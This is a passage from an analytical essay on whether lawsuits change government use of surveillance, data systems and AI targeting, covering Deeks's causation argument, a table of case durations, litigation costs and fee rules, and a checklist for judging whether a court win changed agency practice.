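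Courts dismissed *Jaber*, a lawsuit over a drone strike, and the Pentagon can be nearly as confident that they would dismiss a challenge to AI targeting. Officials who run face recognition or social media monitoring have more reason to worry, because judges have let some suits over these programs proceed.

The close timing is good evidence that the lawsuits mattered, and the Bagram official more or less admitted it. But officials may have been working on a change already and used the court's deadline to finish it. The attorney general, for example, had set up a group to review the state secrets rules before the *Jeppesen* ruling. Deeks finds that pressure from Congress, allies or the public poorly explains most of her cases. Congress, for instance, often wanted harsher policies than the president did. She accepts that the opinions of journalists, academics and other elites may have contributed,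 and that she can't prove causation without records of the government's internal discussions.

Her examples also include only cases in which something changed. Estimating how often lawsuits have this effect would require counting the suits after which officials did nothing. The changes could also be modest. In 2004 the government set up hearings for Guantánamo prisoners to "get ahead of the curve", as a senior Pentagon official put it, but the Supreme Court found the hearings inadequate in 2008.

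Deeks assumed that the executive branch regards court rulings as binding and tends to follow them. The compliance record since 2025 makes that assumption riskier. An administration that expects to win at the Supreme Court has less reason to compromise early.

### How long it takes and what it costs

The table shows how long some lawsuits over data, software and AI have taken, from filing to the final order, or to the latest order in open cases.

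| Case | Filed | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in California | March 2026 | Judgment in August 2026, open to appeal | Under 6 months |
| Palantir against the Army | June 2016 | Win upheld in September 2018 | Over 2 years |
| Robert Williams against Detroit | April 2021 | Settlement in June 2024 | Over 3 years |
| Houston teachers | 2014 | Settlement in October 2017 | Over 3 years |
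| *Hepting v. AT&T* | January 2006 | Final loss in October 2012 | Over 6 years |
| Wikimedia against the NSA | March 2015 | Final loss in February 2023 | Almost 8 years |
| Idaho disability budgets | 2012 | State in contempt in 2025, new system unfinished | About 13 years |
| *Fazaga* against the FBI | February 2011 | Back in the trial court in April 2026 | 15 years |

Companies that challenged one formal decision got an answer fastest, and people who challenged secret surveillance waited longest and got the least. This pattern makes sense, though the cases aren't a random sample. Three years is a reasonable guess for how long a suit against a city or school district takes to settle. The agency may well have replaced the software by then, so an early injunction is often more useful than the final judgment.

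Figures on what these lawsuits cost are harder to find. Based on the legal fees in the Idaho and Houston cases, a suit over a single state or local system seems to cost a few hundred thousand dollars to bring to a ruling or settlement, and more if the other side appeals. Judges award fees only for hours they consider reasonable, so the real cost is probably higher.

Winning a lawsuit against a federal agency doesn't guarantee repayment of legal fees. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, the government doesn't have to pay the winner's lawyers if its position was "substantially justified". The act also caps hourly rates and excludes companies worth more than $7 million.

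### Checking whether a win changed practice

Someone judging the effect of a win should look for evidence on these points:

- Is the order still in force? Check for a stay, an appeal and an expiry date.
- Whom does it cover? After *CASA*, an injunction may protect only the people who sued.
- Does it restrict a practice or only one product?
- What do the numbers show? Compare scans, flags or searches before and after the order, and how often staff overrule the software.
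- Who checks compliance? An outside monitor with access to the system's logs is much better than a sworn statement from the agency.
- Has the agency reached the same result another way, for example by buying data it can no longer collect?
- Has the agency since reissued the decision, or has Congress changed the law?
- Did similar agencies that nobody sued make the same change? If they did, the lawsuit may not have been the cause.
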